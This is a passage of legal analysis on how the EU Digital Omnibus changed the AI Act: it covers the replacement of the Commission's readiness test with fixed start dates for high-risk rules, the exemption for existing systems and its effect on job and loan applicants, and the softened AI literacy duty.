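The proposed article provided for a single decision on Chapter III as a whole, which would start both the six-month and the twelve-month period. Nothing in the article allowed the Commission to proceed use by use, although the Danish note refers to "decisions" in the plural. The Commission could not have started the rules for recruitment tools in early 2027 and left biometric systems for later. It also could not have started the duty to keep logs before the duties on data, even though the draft on logging was further along. The article had no procedure for withdrawing a decision if, say, an important standard turned out to be flawed.

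Parliament and Council would have had no formal part in the decision. When an EU law leaves something to the Commission, it often provides for a delegated act, which Parliament or Council can block, or an implementing act, which a committee of member state representatives usually examines first. The Commission instead proposed a plain decision, which it called the fastest procedure. It argued that the decision would only confirm that the support existed, and would not amend or supplement the Act or set uniform conditions for carrying it out. The law itself would then set the dates.

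This reasoning is unconvincing because the open wording would have let the Commission decide when companies became liable to fines, by judging whether its own guidelines and the standards it had requested were good enough. The reasoning would be convincing if readiness were a simple fact, such as whether a standard has appeared in the Official Journal.

Many governments were uneasy about this approach, including some that supported a delay. Luca Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries question proposed approach for delaying AI Act's key duties*, based on an internal document, that member states found the approach short on clear criteria, predictability and involvement of national authorities. Later in the negotiations, Agence Europe's *EU27 propose new amendments to Omnibus on AI* reported that several governments saw the Commission's power to trigger an early start as a source of legal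 uncertainty.

Bulgaria supported the mechanism but wanted a stronger role for member states and the AI Board. This would have limited the Commission's discretion but done little to help companies predict the date, because they would also have had to follow the views of 27 governments.

### The old deadline that stayed in the text

Under the existing point (c) of Article 113, Article 6(1), the rule for AI in regulated products, and "the corresponding obligations" apply from 2 August 2027. The Commission left this point unchanged and added point (d) after it, as a side-by-side comparison in *EU Digital Omnibus Proposal* (2025), a briefing by the law firm William Fry, shows.

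Points (c) and (d) gave different start dates for Article 6(1). Without a Commission decision, it would have applied from 2 August 2027 under point (c) but from 2 August 2028 under point (d), which would have postponed Section 1 of Chapter III, where Article 6(1) appears.

A court would probably have followed point (d), since it was newer and the recitals clearly explained the later date. But the conflict also affected duties outside the postponed sections, such as reporting serious incidents. The Commission had told governments that these duties might formally apply but have no practical effect. It argued that no AI system counts as high-risk until Article 6 applies, so nobody has to fulfil them. It used this argument for Article 86, which gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions made with the help of high-risk AI.

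The argument works for Annex III systems, but for Annex I systems it depends on Article 6(1) not applying, and point (c) stated that Article 6(1) would apply from August 2027. A lift manufacturer who read the text literally might have concluded that the AI in its safety system would become high-risk that month, a year before most of the requirements for it took effect. Parliament and Council could fix this with a small amendment, but it was an awkward mistake in a proposal meant to create legal certainty.

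### Planning for an unknown date

Suppose the maker of the CV-screening tool had reviewed its plans on 1 January 2027, with no decision yet. The rules could have started to apply as early as 1 July or as late as 2 December, a range of five months. With still no decision, the range would have shrunk to about a month by 1 May and to zero on 2 June. On 1 January 2027, a maker of Annex I products would have faced a range of seven months, from 1 January to 2 August 2028.

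The company would always have had at least six months' notice. That may be enough to finish documenting a tool that already works well, but it is short if the company discovers that it has to collect new training data.

The start date also affected which products the rules would cover. Under the proposal, a system already on the market when the rules started would be exempt until its design changed significantly. A CV tool launched on 1 September 2027 would have been exempt if the Commission had made no decision. If the Commission had made a decision on 1 February 2027, the rules would have started on 1 August, and the same tool would have had to comply from launch.

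Companies objected to this uncertainty even though most wanted more time. The *Simplification Project AI Act Workshop Report* (2026) from CIPL, a data policy think tank, argues that organisations need fixed dates to plan budgets, internal responsibilities and the release of new systems. It calls a date that can move "out of touch with the realities of corporate compliance planning" and prefers a fixed end date even where standards are late.

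The Commission answered that the backstops already provided fixed end dates and that it would keep companies informed about the progress of the support tools. This helps only in part, because a company that planned for the backstop could have had much less time than it expected, and it would not have learned from regular updates on the standards what the Commission considered adequate.

A cautious company could have planned for the earliest possible date instead. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) points out that the requirements in Articles 9 to 17 are fixed in the Act, whereas the draft standards can still change. Work on risk management or documentation would therefore not have been wasted if the start date moved. William Fry advised clients to keep preparing because nobody knew when the Commission would decide or whether the proposal would pass.

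Not every company followed such advice. Bertuzzi (2026), in *What the EU AI Act delay means for the industry*, reported in January that the proposed delay was slowing investment in compliance, although experts saw advantages for companies that prepared early. Any proposal to postpone the rules would probably have slowed investment somewhat, but the readiness test made the problem worse for companies that wanted to prepare, because their compliance managers could not give the board a date.

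### Legal certainty and fundamental rights

In *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*, the law firm Kennedys expected the vague wording to cause disputes over what had to be in place before the Commission could make its decision, what would follow if standards covered only some of the requirements, and how companies should show compliance in the meantime. IAPP's *A view from Brussels* contrasted the original Act's clear deadline with a new timeline that it called "clunky and uncertain" for developers, their customers and regulators.

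The Commission could reply that the original deadline also left companies in legal uncertainty, since they knew the date but not what an authority would accept as compliance. But the Commission could have reduced uncertainty about both the date and compliance by listing the necessary standards and guidelines in the article itself, so that everyone could follow their progress and estimate the date. It left out such a list to preserve flexibility.

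The EU's data protection authorities were more concerned about the people whom AI systems assess. In early 2026, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions, issued a joint opinion. Reed Smith's *EDPB EDPS issue joint opinion on the EU Digital Omnibus on AI* reports that they questioned whether a movable deadline would undermine legal certainty and worried about fundamental rights in such a fast-changing field. DLA Piper's *Navigating Simplification Without Sacrificing Safeguards* (2026) reports that they asked legislators to consider keeping the original timetable or, if that was not feasible, to keep the delay as short as possible. They gave transparency as an example of a duty that could start on time even if others were delayed.

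Austria's Chamber of Labour, which represents employees, also objected. *Digital Omnibus Package* (2026), a paper from its Brussels office, AK Europa, warned that postponing the date could create further legal uncertainty.

The Commission maintained that the proposal would not alter the Act's effect on fundamental rights, because it changed neither the systems covered nor the requirements for them. That is true once the rules apply, but rules that start in December 2027 do not protect a job applicant whom a biased tool rejected that spring.

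This is a strong objection to delay but a weaker one to a movable date. Under the formula, the rules could have started before the backstop but never after it, so for job applicants the readiness test was at least as good as a fixed date of 2 December 2027, and possibly several months better. Companies objected for the opposite reason, that an early decision would have given them less time. Both sides appealed to legal certainty, but the data protection authorities wanted the original date or something close to it, while many companies were content with a much later fixed date.

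### If no amendment had been in force by August 2026

A Commission proposal does not suspend the law it seeks to change. If no amendment had been in force by 2 August 2026, the high-risk rules would have applied to Annex III systems from that day, whether or not standards were ready. The software company would have needed to complete a conformity assessment before putting a new CV tool on the market, and the supermarket chain would have had to tell its job applicants that it was using one. Tools sold before that date would have remained exempt until their design changed significantly. Makers of Annex I products would have had another year, until 2 August 2027.

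If the amendment had been adopted a few weeks late, the duties would have started in August, stopped when it entered into force, and started again in 2027. According to Bertuzzi's January article, some governments suggested retroactive fixes. These could have protected companies from fines for the weeks in between, but would have been unfair to those that had paid to comply on time. They would also have left it unclear whether a rejected applicant who had asked for an explanation under Article 86 during those weeks was still entitled to one. National authorities could have promised not to enforce the duties for a while, but the duties would still have been legally binding.

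The Commission tried to reduce this risk by proposing that the amendment enter into force on the third day after publication. Denmark told the other governments in a note that speed on the new dates was of the utmost importance, and asked for an agreement before 2 August. Governments that wanted a delay were under the most time pressure, because failed negotiations would have left them with the original date. They had good reason to give up the readiness test if an argument over what counted as "adequate" threatened to hold up the whole amendment.

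## How Parliament and Council replaced the readiness test with fixed dates

Parliament and Council agreed on the start dates before they agreed on the rest of the package. By 26 March 2026 both had adopted negotiating positions that turned the Commission's backstops into fixed dates of 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. They took another six weeks to settle their disputes over other provisions.

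### From two mandates to the Official Journal

Parliament and Council must adopt the same text before a proposal becomes EU law. To agree faster, each usually adopts a negotiating mandate, and their representatives then look for a compromise in trilogues, which are closed meetings with the Commission.

At a meeting of their ambassadors on 25 February, governments asked for a quick agreement to give the market certainty before 2 August, according to the Council of the EU's *Revised mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026). The ambassadors approved the Council's mandate on 13 March, while Cyprus held the presidency.

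Parliament's internal market and civil liberties committees shared the file. Their rapporteurs, who draft the committees' report and negotiate for Parliament, were Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of the centre-right EPP group, and Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the liberal Renew group. The full Parliament adopted its position eight days after the committees voted, and the first trilogue took place the same day.

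The table below draws on the Council of the EU's *Timeline*, a briefing by Parliament's research service and the amending regulation. The committee votes come from Agence Europe's *Report on revision of Artificial Intelligence Act largely adopted* and *Provisional agreement on ‘digital omnibus’ gets green light* (2026). The plenary votes come from the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2026) and its press release of 16 June.

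| Date in 2026 | Step | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 March | Council mandate | – | – | – |
| 18 March | Committees adopt their report | 101 | 9 | 8 |
| 26 March | Parliament adopts its position; first trilogue | 569 | 45 | 23 |
| 28 April | Second trilogue, no agreement | – | – | – |
| 7 May | Provisional agreement | – | – | – |
| 2 June | Committees approve the agreement | 93 | 4 | 15 |
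| 16 June | Parliament's final vote | 423 | 57 | 174 |
| 29 June | Council's final approval | – | – | – |
| 8 July | Signature | – | – | – |
| 24 July | Publication in the Official Journal | – | – | – |
| 27 July | Entry into force | – | – | – |

By mid-April the negotiators had agreed on a number of points, mainly technical details, as Agence Europe's *European Parliament and EU Council agree on technical points of AI Omnibus* reported. In its note of 17 April, the Council of the EU listed five political questions for the second trilogue:

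- how to word a ban on AI that generates sexual deepfakes or child sexual abuse material
- whether to move all the product laws in Section A of Annex I to Section B
- whether the AI Office alone should supervise certain AI systems
- how much extra time to give existing generative systems to mark their output
- when member states must have a regulatory sandbox, a supervised environment in which companies can develop and test AI

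The start dates of the high-risk rules were not on the list. Judging by the note, Parliament and the Council disagreed most over product law. Parliament's plan would have largely exempted products such as toys, lifts and medical devices from the high-risk rules for the foreseeable future, and the presidency found no support for it among governments.

After the second trilogue failed, Virkkunen said she was "very confident" about the next one, on 6 May, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission confident of agreement between EU Council and European Parliament*. The negotiators reached a deal early on 7 May that moved only machinery to Section B. The ambassadors confirmed the deal on 13 May, the law firm A&O Shearman reported.

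Questions that had little to do with the delay held up its adoption. Parliament and Council could have adopted the new dates in a short, separate law, but they kept the package together. While they argued, the August deadline for companies was approaching, and neither institution wanted to keep it.

Support in Parliament fell from 89% of the members taking part in the March plenary vote to 65% in June, mainly because abstentions rose from 23 to 174. Both votes covered the whole package, and the start dates were the same each time, so the drop probably had more to do with other parts of the compromise. The text would have passed even if everyone who abstained had voted against it.

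An EU regulation enters into force on the twentieth day after publication unless it sets another date. For a text published on 24 July, that would have been 13 August, eleven days after the high-risk rules were due to start applying. The European Parliament and Council avoided this gap by keeping the Commission's proposal for entry into force on the third day after publication, which they justified on grounds of urgency.

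### Why both institutions chose fixed dates

Both institutions gave legal certainty as their main reason for fixing the dates. They shared a concern that the Commission's version would leave the rules' start date uncertain, according to Inside Privacy's *MEPs Adopt Joint Position on Proposed Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Parliament wanted fixed dates for predictability, as SCL's *European Parliament agrees position on AI Act changes* (2026) reports. The Council's presidency also promised greater legal certainty, in a statement reproduced in EACCNY's *Council Agrees Position to Streamline Rules on Artificial Intelligence*. The Cypriot minister Marilena Raouna repeated the point after the final approval in June, according to Politis' *Council Gives Final Approval to Simplified EU Artificial Intelligence Rules*.

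The Council left most of the Commission's proposal unchanged (Niestadt, 2026, *Parliament's emerging position on the Digital Omnibus on AI*). The readiness test was one of a few points on which it disagreed with the Commission, and Parliament's committees took the same view of the test five days later.

Parliament and Council both used the outer limits that the Commission had already proposed, which probably explains why the dates caused so little trouble in the negotiations. Any other date would have reopened the argument about how long the standards would take. Fixed dates also let Parliament and Council decide when the high-risk rules would apply, a decision the readiness test would have left to the Commission alone.

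Dropping the readiness test did not disadvantage companies, because a Commission decision could only have made the high-risk rules apply earlier. The people these systems assess lost a chance of earlier protection, though a slim one given the state of the standards.

Of the two rapporteurs, Kokalari said that the deal would make the rules more workable and "pause the high-risk requirements", while McNamara spoke mainly about the ban on apps that create fake nude images. When it announced the agreement, Parliament still explained the postponement as a way to ensure that the necessary standards and support measures are in place, although the length of the delay no longer depended on whether they were.

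### The new Article 113

In a trilogue, negotiators work from a four-column document with the Commission's proposal, Parliament's mandate, the Council's mandate and the agreed text. The version completed on 8 May 2026, the day after the deal, shows that the final Article 113 combines a correction from the Council with one from Parliament.

| Question | Proposal | Council mandate | Parliament mandate | Adopted text |
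|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the start depend on a Commission decision? | Yes, up to the backstop dates | No | No | No |
| What happens to the old point (c), with its date of 2 August 2027? | It stays | A new point (c) replaces it | It stays | A new point (c) replaces it |
| Does the delay also cover Article 6(5)? | Yes | Yes | No | No |

Parliament's mandate still contained the contradiction between points (c) and (d) over AI in regulated products. The Council corrected this by writing the new dates into point (c) itself, and the negotiators adopted that solution. The Act now sets a single date for lift manufacturers, 2 August 2028.

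Parliament's correction concerned the Commission's own duty to issue guidelines. The delay covers Section 1 of Chapter III, which contains the rules on classification. One of them, Article 6(5), requires the Commission to issue the overdue guidelines on classification. The proposal would have postponed this provision together with the duties that the guidelines are meant to explain. The Commission could then have argued that it owed companies no guidelines until the day they had to comply.

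The adopted point (c) therefore postpones Sections 1 to 3 "with the exception of Article 6(5)". The exception set no new deadline for the Commission's guidelines, although the old one had passed almost six months before the amending regulation entered into force. But the Commission cannot use the postponement to justify finishing them later.

### What replaced the readiness test

The Commission had written in its recital that experience justified a mechanism linking the start of the rules to the available support. Parliament and Council deleted this passage and wrote instead, in recital 40 of the amending regulation, that the Commission "should ensure" that the support measures are in place "in due time". Their reasons were legal certainty and the wish to avoid further delays.

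This means companies, rather than the Commission, bear the consequences if the support is late. Under the proposal, companies would have had to comply only once the Commission had confirmed that the support was adequate or the backstop dates had arrived. The adopted law requires them to comply on the fixed dates even if the Commission has not delivered its part of the support, and nobody has to formally declare the support sufficient. Recital 40 creates no enforceable duty, because recitals are not binding on their own.

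The articles are firmer on a few items, for which Parliament and Council set delivery dates:

| Support measure | Due | Time before the duties start |
|---|---|---|
| Guidelines on combining the AI Act's procedures with those of product law (Article 96) | 1 August 2027 | 12 months for Annex I systems |
| Delegated acts limiting AI Act requirements where product law gives equivalent protection (Article 2) | 2 August 2027 | 12 months for Annex I systems |
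| National regulatory sandboxes (Article 57) | 2 August 2027 | 4 months for Annex III systems, 12 for Annex I systems |
| Guidance on monitoring after the sale, with a template (Article 72) | 2 September 2027 | 3 months for Annex III systems, 11 for Annex I systems |

The guidelines due on 1 August 2027 are for manufacturers whose products fall under Section A of Annex I. They will explain how to add the AI Act's risk management and quality management to the systems manufacturers already run under product law, without duplicating work. A year should be enough to adjust existing procedures.

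The delegated acts could leave manufacturers less time than the table suggests. After the Commission adopts such an act, Parliament and Council have three months to object, and either can extend this by another three. An act adopted on the last possible day might not enter into force until early February 2028, six months before the duties start. Until then, a manufacturer could not be sure which requirements would still apply to its product.

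Member states are responsible for the sandboxes. The original Act required them by 2 August 2026, and the Council wanted to extend the deadline to 2 December 2027, the day the rules for Annex III systems start. Parliament objected that companies should have access to them well before then. The agreed date may leave a company only four months to test a recruitment tool under supervision before it has to comply, which is short for a project that begins with an application and an agreed plan.

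For the maker of the CV-screening tool, the most relevant date is 2 September 2027, the Commission's deadline for explaining how providers should plan the monitoring of their systems after the sale. The plan is part of the technical documentation, which must be complete before a new tool goes on the market. A company launching a tool on 2 December 2027 has three months to turn the guidance into a plan. The Commission's own proposal had allowed six months between adequate support and the start of the duties for Annex III systems. The Commission's template is voluntary, however, so a company can write its plan earlier and adjust it later.

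The guidance that would help this company most has no delivery date. Article 96 requires the Commission to write guidelines on the core requirements for high-risk systems, such as those on data and human oversight, and on responsibility along the supply chain. It now also mentions deployers' duties under Article 26, and guidance on those would help the supermarket chain that buys the tool. The simplified documentation form for smaller companies and the questionnaire for fundamental rights impact assessments have no date either.

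The law also requires the Commission to request, "without undue delay", standards that help manufacturers comply with the AI Act and product law at the same time. Developing these joint standards is unlikely to be quick, because under recital 21 they should build on the AI Act standards that the Commission has already cited in the Official Journal. By October 2026 it had cited only one, so most of the standards needed as a basis were still missing.

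The Commission can still miss a delivery date, as it did for the classification guidelines, and that delay gave companies no right to wait for them. Parliament or a member state could sue the Commission for failure to act, but a judgment would probably come after the duties had started.

### If the standards are late again

The rules for Annex III systems will apply on 2 December 2027 even if important standards are still missing. Article 113 contains no exception for missing standards, and the Commission has no power to create one, because Article 113 is not among the articles under which Article 97 allows it to adopt delegated acts. The Commission can use such acts to change the list of high-risk uses or the content of the technical documentation, for example, but not the start dates.

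The Commission could still fill the gap with common specifications if it began work early enough for companies to use them. The reform of EU standards law it proposed in October 2026 might make this easier, but Parliament and Council have to adopt the reform first and may not finish in time.

If the Commission offered only guidelines, providers of biometric systems would still need a notified body, and some manufacturers of Annex I products could not avoid an outside check.

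Only another amending regulation could postpone the dates again. The first took 250 days from the Commission's proposal to its entry into force, even though Parliament and the Council treated it as urgent and agreed on the dates from the start. At the same pace, the Commission would have to propose a second delay by late March 2027 for Annex III systems and by late November 2027 for Annex I systems for it to take effect in time.

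The first of these dates is awkward because the standards on data and bias may not take effect until August or September 2027. The Commission would have to decide in the spring whether to ask for more time, before knowing whether the standards would arrive. If it waited until the autumn, Parliament and Council would have two or three months to pass the extension.

Parliament and Council say in recital 40 that they want to avoid further delays, but this political commitment does not stop them from changing the law again. They could also cite the same reasons for a second delay that they accepted in 2026, namely late standards and guidance. A second delay would be harder to defend, however, because companies have known the requirements since 2024, the first standard is in place, and the Commission would have to explain why it had again failed to prepare the support on time.

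The first delay may make the new dates less credible. A company that spent money to be ready for August 2026 saw competitors gain sixteen months by waiting, so it might reasonably wait this time. Waiting would be risky, because without a second delay the company would have to collect data, test its system and write the documentation in the few months that remain, or keep its new product off the EU market until it has finished.

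## What the later dates mean for existing systems and the people they assess

Article 111(2) of the AI Act exempts high-risk systems already on the market by the fixed dates when the rules start to apply, unless their design later changes significantly. The delay gave companies more time to prepare, but it also increased the number of systems that may never have to comply.

### The exemption for systems already on the market

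The original Act set the cut-off for existing systems at 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) replaced that date with "the date of application of Chapter III". The new wording is loose, since parts of Chapter III already apply, but SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* reads it as the new start date for each class. On that reading, the cut-off is 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems.

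The exemption covers operators, which include both providers and deployers, so a supermarket chain that uses an exempt hiring tool has no deployer duties. The Act's prohibitions still apply to old systems.

The European Commission's *Recital 177* justifies the exemption by the need for legal certainty, time to adapt, and continuity for those who already use a system. Without the exemption, the chain might have to switch off its tool on 2 December 2027 because the vendor had not finished its paperwork.

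Systems intended for public authorities lose the exemption on 2 August 2030, when their providers and deployers must comply even if the design has not changed. The original Act already contained this date, although the law firm Cooley lists it as a new deadline replacing 2 August 2026. It is better read as a limit on the exemption than as a longer delay for the public sector, because a tool first sold to a public job centre in January 2028 has to comply at once. Parliament and Council did not change the 2030 date, so authorities with older Annex III systems now have two years and eight months after the start date to comply, instead of four years.

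### Three versions of a hiring tool

The exemption also covers later copies of a product already on the market. Parliament and Council state in recital 39 that if a company has lawfully placed at least one unit on the market before the cut-off, it may keep selling other units of the same type and model without additional obligations or certification.

Suppose the software company sells its CV-screening tool to a first customer on 15 November 2027, without a conformity assessment. The supermarket chain buys the same version in March 2029. Both sales are exempt, because the first took place seventeen days before the rules started. A competitor that launches a similar tool in January 2028 must first complete the assessment, and its customers take on the deployer duties. In June 2029 the first company rebuilds its tool to score video interviews as well. The rebuilt tool needs a conformity assessment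 before it goes on sale.

| Hiring tool | Under the dates of 2024 | Under the amended dates |
|---|---|---|
| First sold in June 2026 | Exempt | Exempt |
| First sold in November 2027 | Must comply | Exempt |
| Same version, new customer in March 2029 | Must comply | Exempt |
| November 2027 tool after the redesign of June 2029 | Must comply | Must comply |
| Competitor's tool, first sold in January 2028 | Must comply | Must comply |
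| November 2027 tool, if intended for a public job centre | Must comply | Must comply by 2 August 2030 |

The terms "unit", "type" and "model" suit physical products such as lifts better than software. A company that sells access to a cloud-hosted tool may configure it differently for each employer, and recital 39 gives no test for when two configurations are still the same model. The recital is also slightly inconsistent, because later units remain exempt as long as the design "remains unchanged", yet only a "significant change" triggers the duties. Cooley reads the exemption as requiring a "materially unchanged" design, which resolves the inconsistency and fits the wording of the article.

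### Why the delay enlarges the exempt stock

The original dates would have required hiring tools first marketed between 2 August 2026 and 1 December 2027 to comply from launch. These tools are now exempt, and for private employers the exemption has no end date. An applicant in 2030 may still be assessed by a tool that the Act never required anyone to test for bias, because the tool was first marketed before 2 December 2027.

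Parliament and Council could have postponed the duties without this effect by leaving the old cut-off in place. Tools launched during the delay would then have had until 2 December 2027 to comply. The original Act worked this way for AI in regulated products, where the cut-off was August 2026 but the duties started in August 2027. The amendment delayed the duties for those products by one year and the cut-off by two.

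That solution would have required companies to bring products their customers already use into compliance, which is the disruption the exemption exists to prevent. But a company that launches a tool in November 2027 will have known the requirements for more than three years. It also gains an advantage over a competitor that launches two months later, which gives it a reason to rush an unfinished product to market. Large customers may limit this advantage by demanding compliance in their contracts.

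### Software that never stays the same

How long the exemption lasts depends on what counts as a significant change. According to recital 177, the term is equivalent in substance to "substantial modification", the Act's test for when a system needs a new conformity assessment. A change is substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the intended purpose. Recital 128 gives a new operating system or software architecture as examples of changes that may affect compliance.

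Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, tries out this test on a retailer's hiring tool. The paper belongs to a series that Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, among others, supported or contributed to. In its clearest case, the retailer starts using the tool to assess its own staff for promotion, feeds it attendance and performance data, and adds a function that analyses candidates' videos. That is likely to be a substantial modification. Four smaller changes are harder to classify:

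- The retailer extends the tool from entry-level posts to all its vacancies.
- It retrains the model on the last twelve months of applications, which may slightly shift results between demographic groups.
- It changes the scoring weights and lowers the cut-off for the shortlist.
- The vendor replaces the underlying general-purpose model with a newer version, and the tool's accuracy changes considerably.

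According to Schnurr, the answer depends largely on what the provider anticipated in its initial conformity assessment. The Act allows a system to keep learning after the sale if the provider determined the changes in advance and documented them.

An exempt tool has never had a conformity assessment against which to compare later changes. An authority could argue that the provider therefore foresaw none of them, so any retraining that alters the scores of men and women is significant. The provider could reply that no change can affect compliance with requirements its tool never had to meet. Until the Commission or a court settles the question, a careful provider would record the state of its tool and its planned updates before the cut-off.

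Changes of purpose raise a similar gap, because Article 111(2) refers only to changes in design, while recital 177 also mentions intended purpose. A retailer that uses an unaltered hiring tool to select staff for promotion might be exempt under the article but not under the recital.

A strict test would bring most hiring tools under the Act within a few updates, since vendors often retrain their models and switch to newer ones. It could also discourage fixes, because a vendor that discovers in 2028 that its tool marks down women might lose the exemption by retraining it.

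The Commission could avoid this in its planned guidelines on substantial modification. Schnurr points to the Commission's draft guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for digital products, where the test is whether an update introduces new or greater risks. Under that test, a correction that only reduces bias would not count as substantial, but a new function for scoring videos would.

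### What rejected applicants lack, and what still protects them

Until December 2027, employers that screen CVs with AI do not have to meet the Act's duties for deployers of high-risk systems, which include telling applicants about the tool and keeping its logs. The record of a rejected applicant's score may therefore be gone by the time she complains.

Loan applicants also have to wait for the fundamental rights impact assessment. Under Article 27, banks that use AI to score private borrowers must work out, before they first use the system, whom it could harm and what they will do if it does.

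Several other protections are already in force. The Act prohibits social scoring, for example. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains that the duty to disclose chatbots has applied since 2 August 2026, whatever the system's risk class. But that duty does not help an applicant whose CV a program ranks in the background.

Data protection law fills part of the gap. Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have serious consequences, and it gives people a right to human intervention where such decisions are allowed. In its 2023 SCHUFA judgment, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be such a decision if the lender relies heavily on it. Article 22 does not apply to job applicants if a recruiter looks at an automated ranking and makes a real choice, because the decision is then not solely automated.

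Equality law applies whether a person or a program makes the decision. In employment, EU directives ban discrimination based on sex, ethnic origin, religion, disability, age and sexual orientation. In lending, EU law covers only sex and racial or ethnic origin, although many countries go further. If a job applicant presents facts that suggest discrimination, the employer must prove that it did not discriminate, but those facts are hard to find when the applicant does not know that a program scored her.

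The delay harms job applicants more than loan applicants, who have some protection under sector rules. Under the Consumer Credit Directive of 2023, which member states had to apply from 20 November 2026, consumers can ask for an explanation and a human review when a lender uses automated processing to assess their creditworthiness. The directive does not cover mortgages. There is no comparable EU law for recruitment.

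### The right to an explanation in the meantime

Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when a deployer bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III and the decision significantly affects them. The deployer must explain the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. As Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86* points out, this right also covers decisions in which a human took part, so it reaches applicants whom Article 22 of the GDPR does not cover.

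In a consumer manual, Austria's Sozialministerium (2025) told readers that the right would apply from 2 August 2026. Formally it does. The chapter list beside the European Commission's *Article 86* places it in Chapter IX, and the legislators postponed only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Other provisions on high-risk systems are in the same position:

| Provision | Effect before 2 December 2027 |
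|---|---|
| Conformity assessment and registration (Articles 43 and 49) | None for Annex III systems, because none yet counts as high-risk |
| Monitoring after the sale and incident reports (Articles 72 and 73) | None, for the same reason |
| Access to documents for equality and other rights bodies (Article 77) | The power exists, but providers do not yet have to produce most of the documents |
| Complaints to a market surveillance authority (Article 85) | Works for rules that already apply, such as the prohibitions |
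| Explanation of individual decisions (Article 86) | None on the Commission's reading |

The right to complain under Article 85 is the most useful of these remedies today because it is not limited to high-risk systems. According to EdLaw's *Remedies and penalties*, anyone with grounds to suspect a breach of the Act can complain. A job applicant could report a company for unlawfully analysing her emotions, but could not yet report one for using unrepresentative training data.

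The Commission argues that nothing is high-risk until Article 6 applies. An applicant is unlikely to defeat this argument by objecting that Article 86 refers to systems "listed in Annex III" and that hiring tools have been on that list since 2024. Annex III takes effect through Article 6(2), which is postponed. The exceptions for harmless systems, in Article 6(3), are postponed too, so if the list alone were enough, Article 86 would cover more systems now than after December 2027.

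Under Article 111(2), the Act, apart from its prohibitions, applies to operators of high-risk systems that reached the market before the cut-off only if the design changes significantly from that date on. Any hiring tool in use today reached the market before then, so even an applicant who won the argument about the list would probably still lose on this point.

The same wording limits the right to an explanation after the rules start. Under Article 86, an employer using a tool first sold in January 2028 would owe a rejected applicant an explanation, but an employer still using an unchanged tool first sold in November 2027 would not. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a paper from the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that people must always have a right to a meaningful explanation, because otherwise they cannot challenge unfair or mistaken decisions.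 The exemption for existing systems is hard to reconcile with that aim, and applicants will usually be unable to find out when the vendor first sold the tool.

### How companies have used the time

Companies' preparations varied widely in surveys before the amendment. In Germany, Deloitte's *AI Act Survey 2024* (2024) found that 26.2% of companies had begun to address the Act and that almost half had not seriously started. About a year before the original start date, Vienna.at reported on a survey by CRIF, EY and Business Circle in which 64% of companies had taken little or no action. In Poland, by contrast, an EY survey that Poland Insight (2026) covered in February 2026 found that over 70% of medium and large companies were taking steps to comply, 13 percentage points more than a year earlier.

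On 1 April, the advisory firm Vision Compliance (2026) reported that 78% of the clients it assessed had taken no meaningful steps towards compliance. The firm sells help with compliance and its sample was limited to clients, so the figure is weak evidence about companies in general. *EU AI Act Readiness (2026)* screened 50 European AI companies between 10 and 12 April and found that 96% had no public position on the Act. The screening used only public information and contacted no company, so it could have missed companies that were preparing without announcing it.

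These results are not comparable, since "taking steps" can mean anything from holding a staff meeting to finishing a risk management system. They also all predate the amending regulation, so they cannot show whether companies have used the extra sixteen months to prepare.

Banks are the best-documented case since the agreement on the delay, though mainly through others' advice to them. In *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*, Clancy (2026) reported in June that banks welcomed the "breather", but they still had to disclose their chatbots to customers from August. DataIQ's *EU AI Act Delays Offer Financial Services More Time, Not Less Responsibility* recommends that banks and insurers use the time to fit their AI governance into the financial rules they already follow.

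By November, Isaca, an association that certifies IT auditors, was urging banks to test their credit-scoring systems for bias immediately, according to IT Finanzmagazin's *Für den Bias-Test im Kreditscoring bleibt nur ein Jahr* (2026). A bank that finds bias has to revise the data, retrain the model and adapt its internal procedures, which takes months. It also has to establish whether it is a provider under the Act, a deployer or both.

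Isaca calls the remaining year the last chance to correct a bias in time. Legally, a bank whose system is in service before 2 December 2027 could stay exempt by leaving it unchanged. But a credit model becomes less accurate as incomes, prices and interest rates change, and retraining it to keep it useful may count as a significant change, which would end the exemption.

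## Changes to AI literacy, registration and the duties of smaller companies

The delay lasts only until a fixed date, but the Commission also wanted to reduce some duties permanently. Its proposal would have removed companies' duty to build up their staff's knowledge of AI and providers' duty to register systems they had judged not to be high-risk. It would also have given somewhat larger companies privileges that the Act reserved for small ones. Parliament and the Council kept both duties in a milder form and accepted most of the privileges.

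### AI literacy

Article 4 applies to almost every organisation that uses AI at work, because it covers systems of every risk class. An accounting firm, for example, has to comply if its staff draft letters with a chatbot. The Act defines AI literacy as the skills and knowledge that people need to use AI in an informed way and to be aware of its opportunities, risks and possible harm. According to the European Commission's *AI Literacy Questions and Answers*, the duty also covers non-employees who use AI on the organisation's behalf, such as contractors.

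| Version | Who has the duty | Operative words |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act of 2024 | Providers and deployers | "ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy" |
| Proposal | Commission and member states | "shall encourage" companies to ensure a sufficient level |
| Amending regulation | Providers and deployers | "take measures to support the development of AI literacy" |

Under the 2024 wording, an authority could ask whether a company's staff knew enough about the AI they were using. It can now ask only what the company has done to help them learn. Under the new article, companies do not have to "guarantee any specific level of AI literacy of any individual".

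The European Commission argued that a uniform AI literacy duty was ineffective because it did not suit every company, and that it especially burdened smaller ones. It also wrote that AI literacy should be a strategic priority whatever the law requires. That is a weak reason for abolishing the duty, which is meant for companies that don't already train their staff and adds little burden for those that do.

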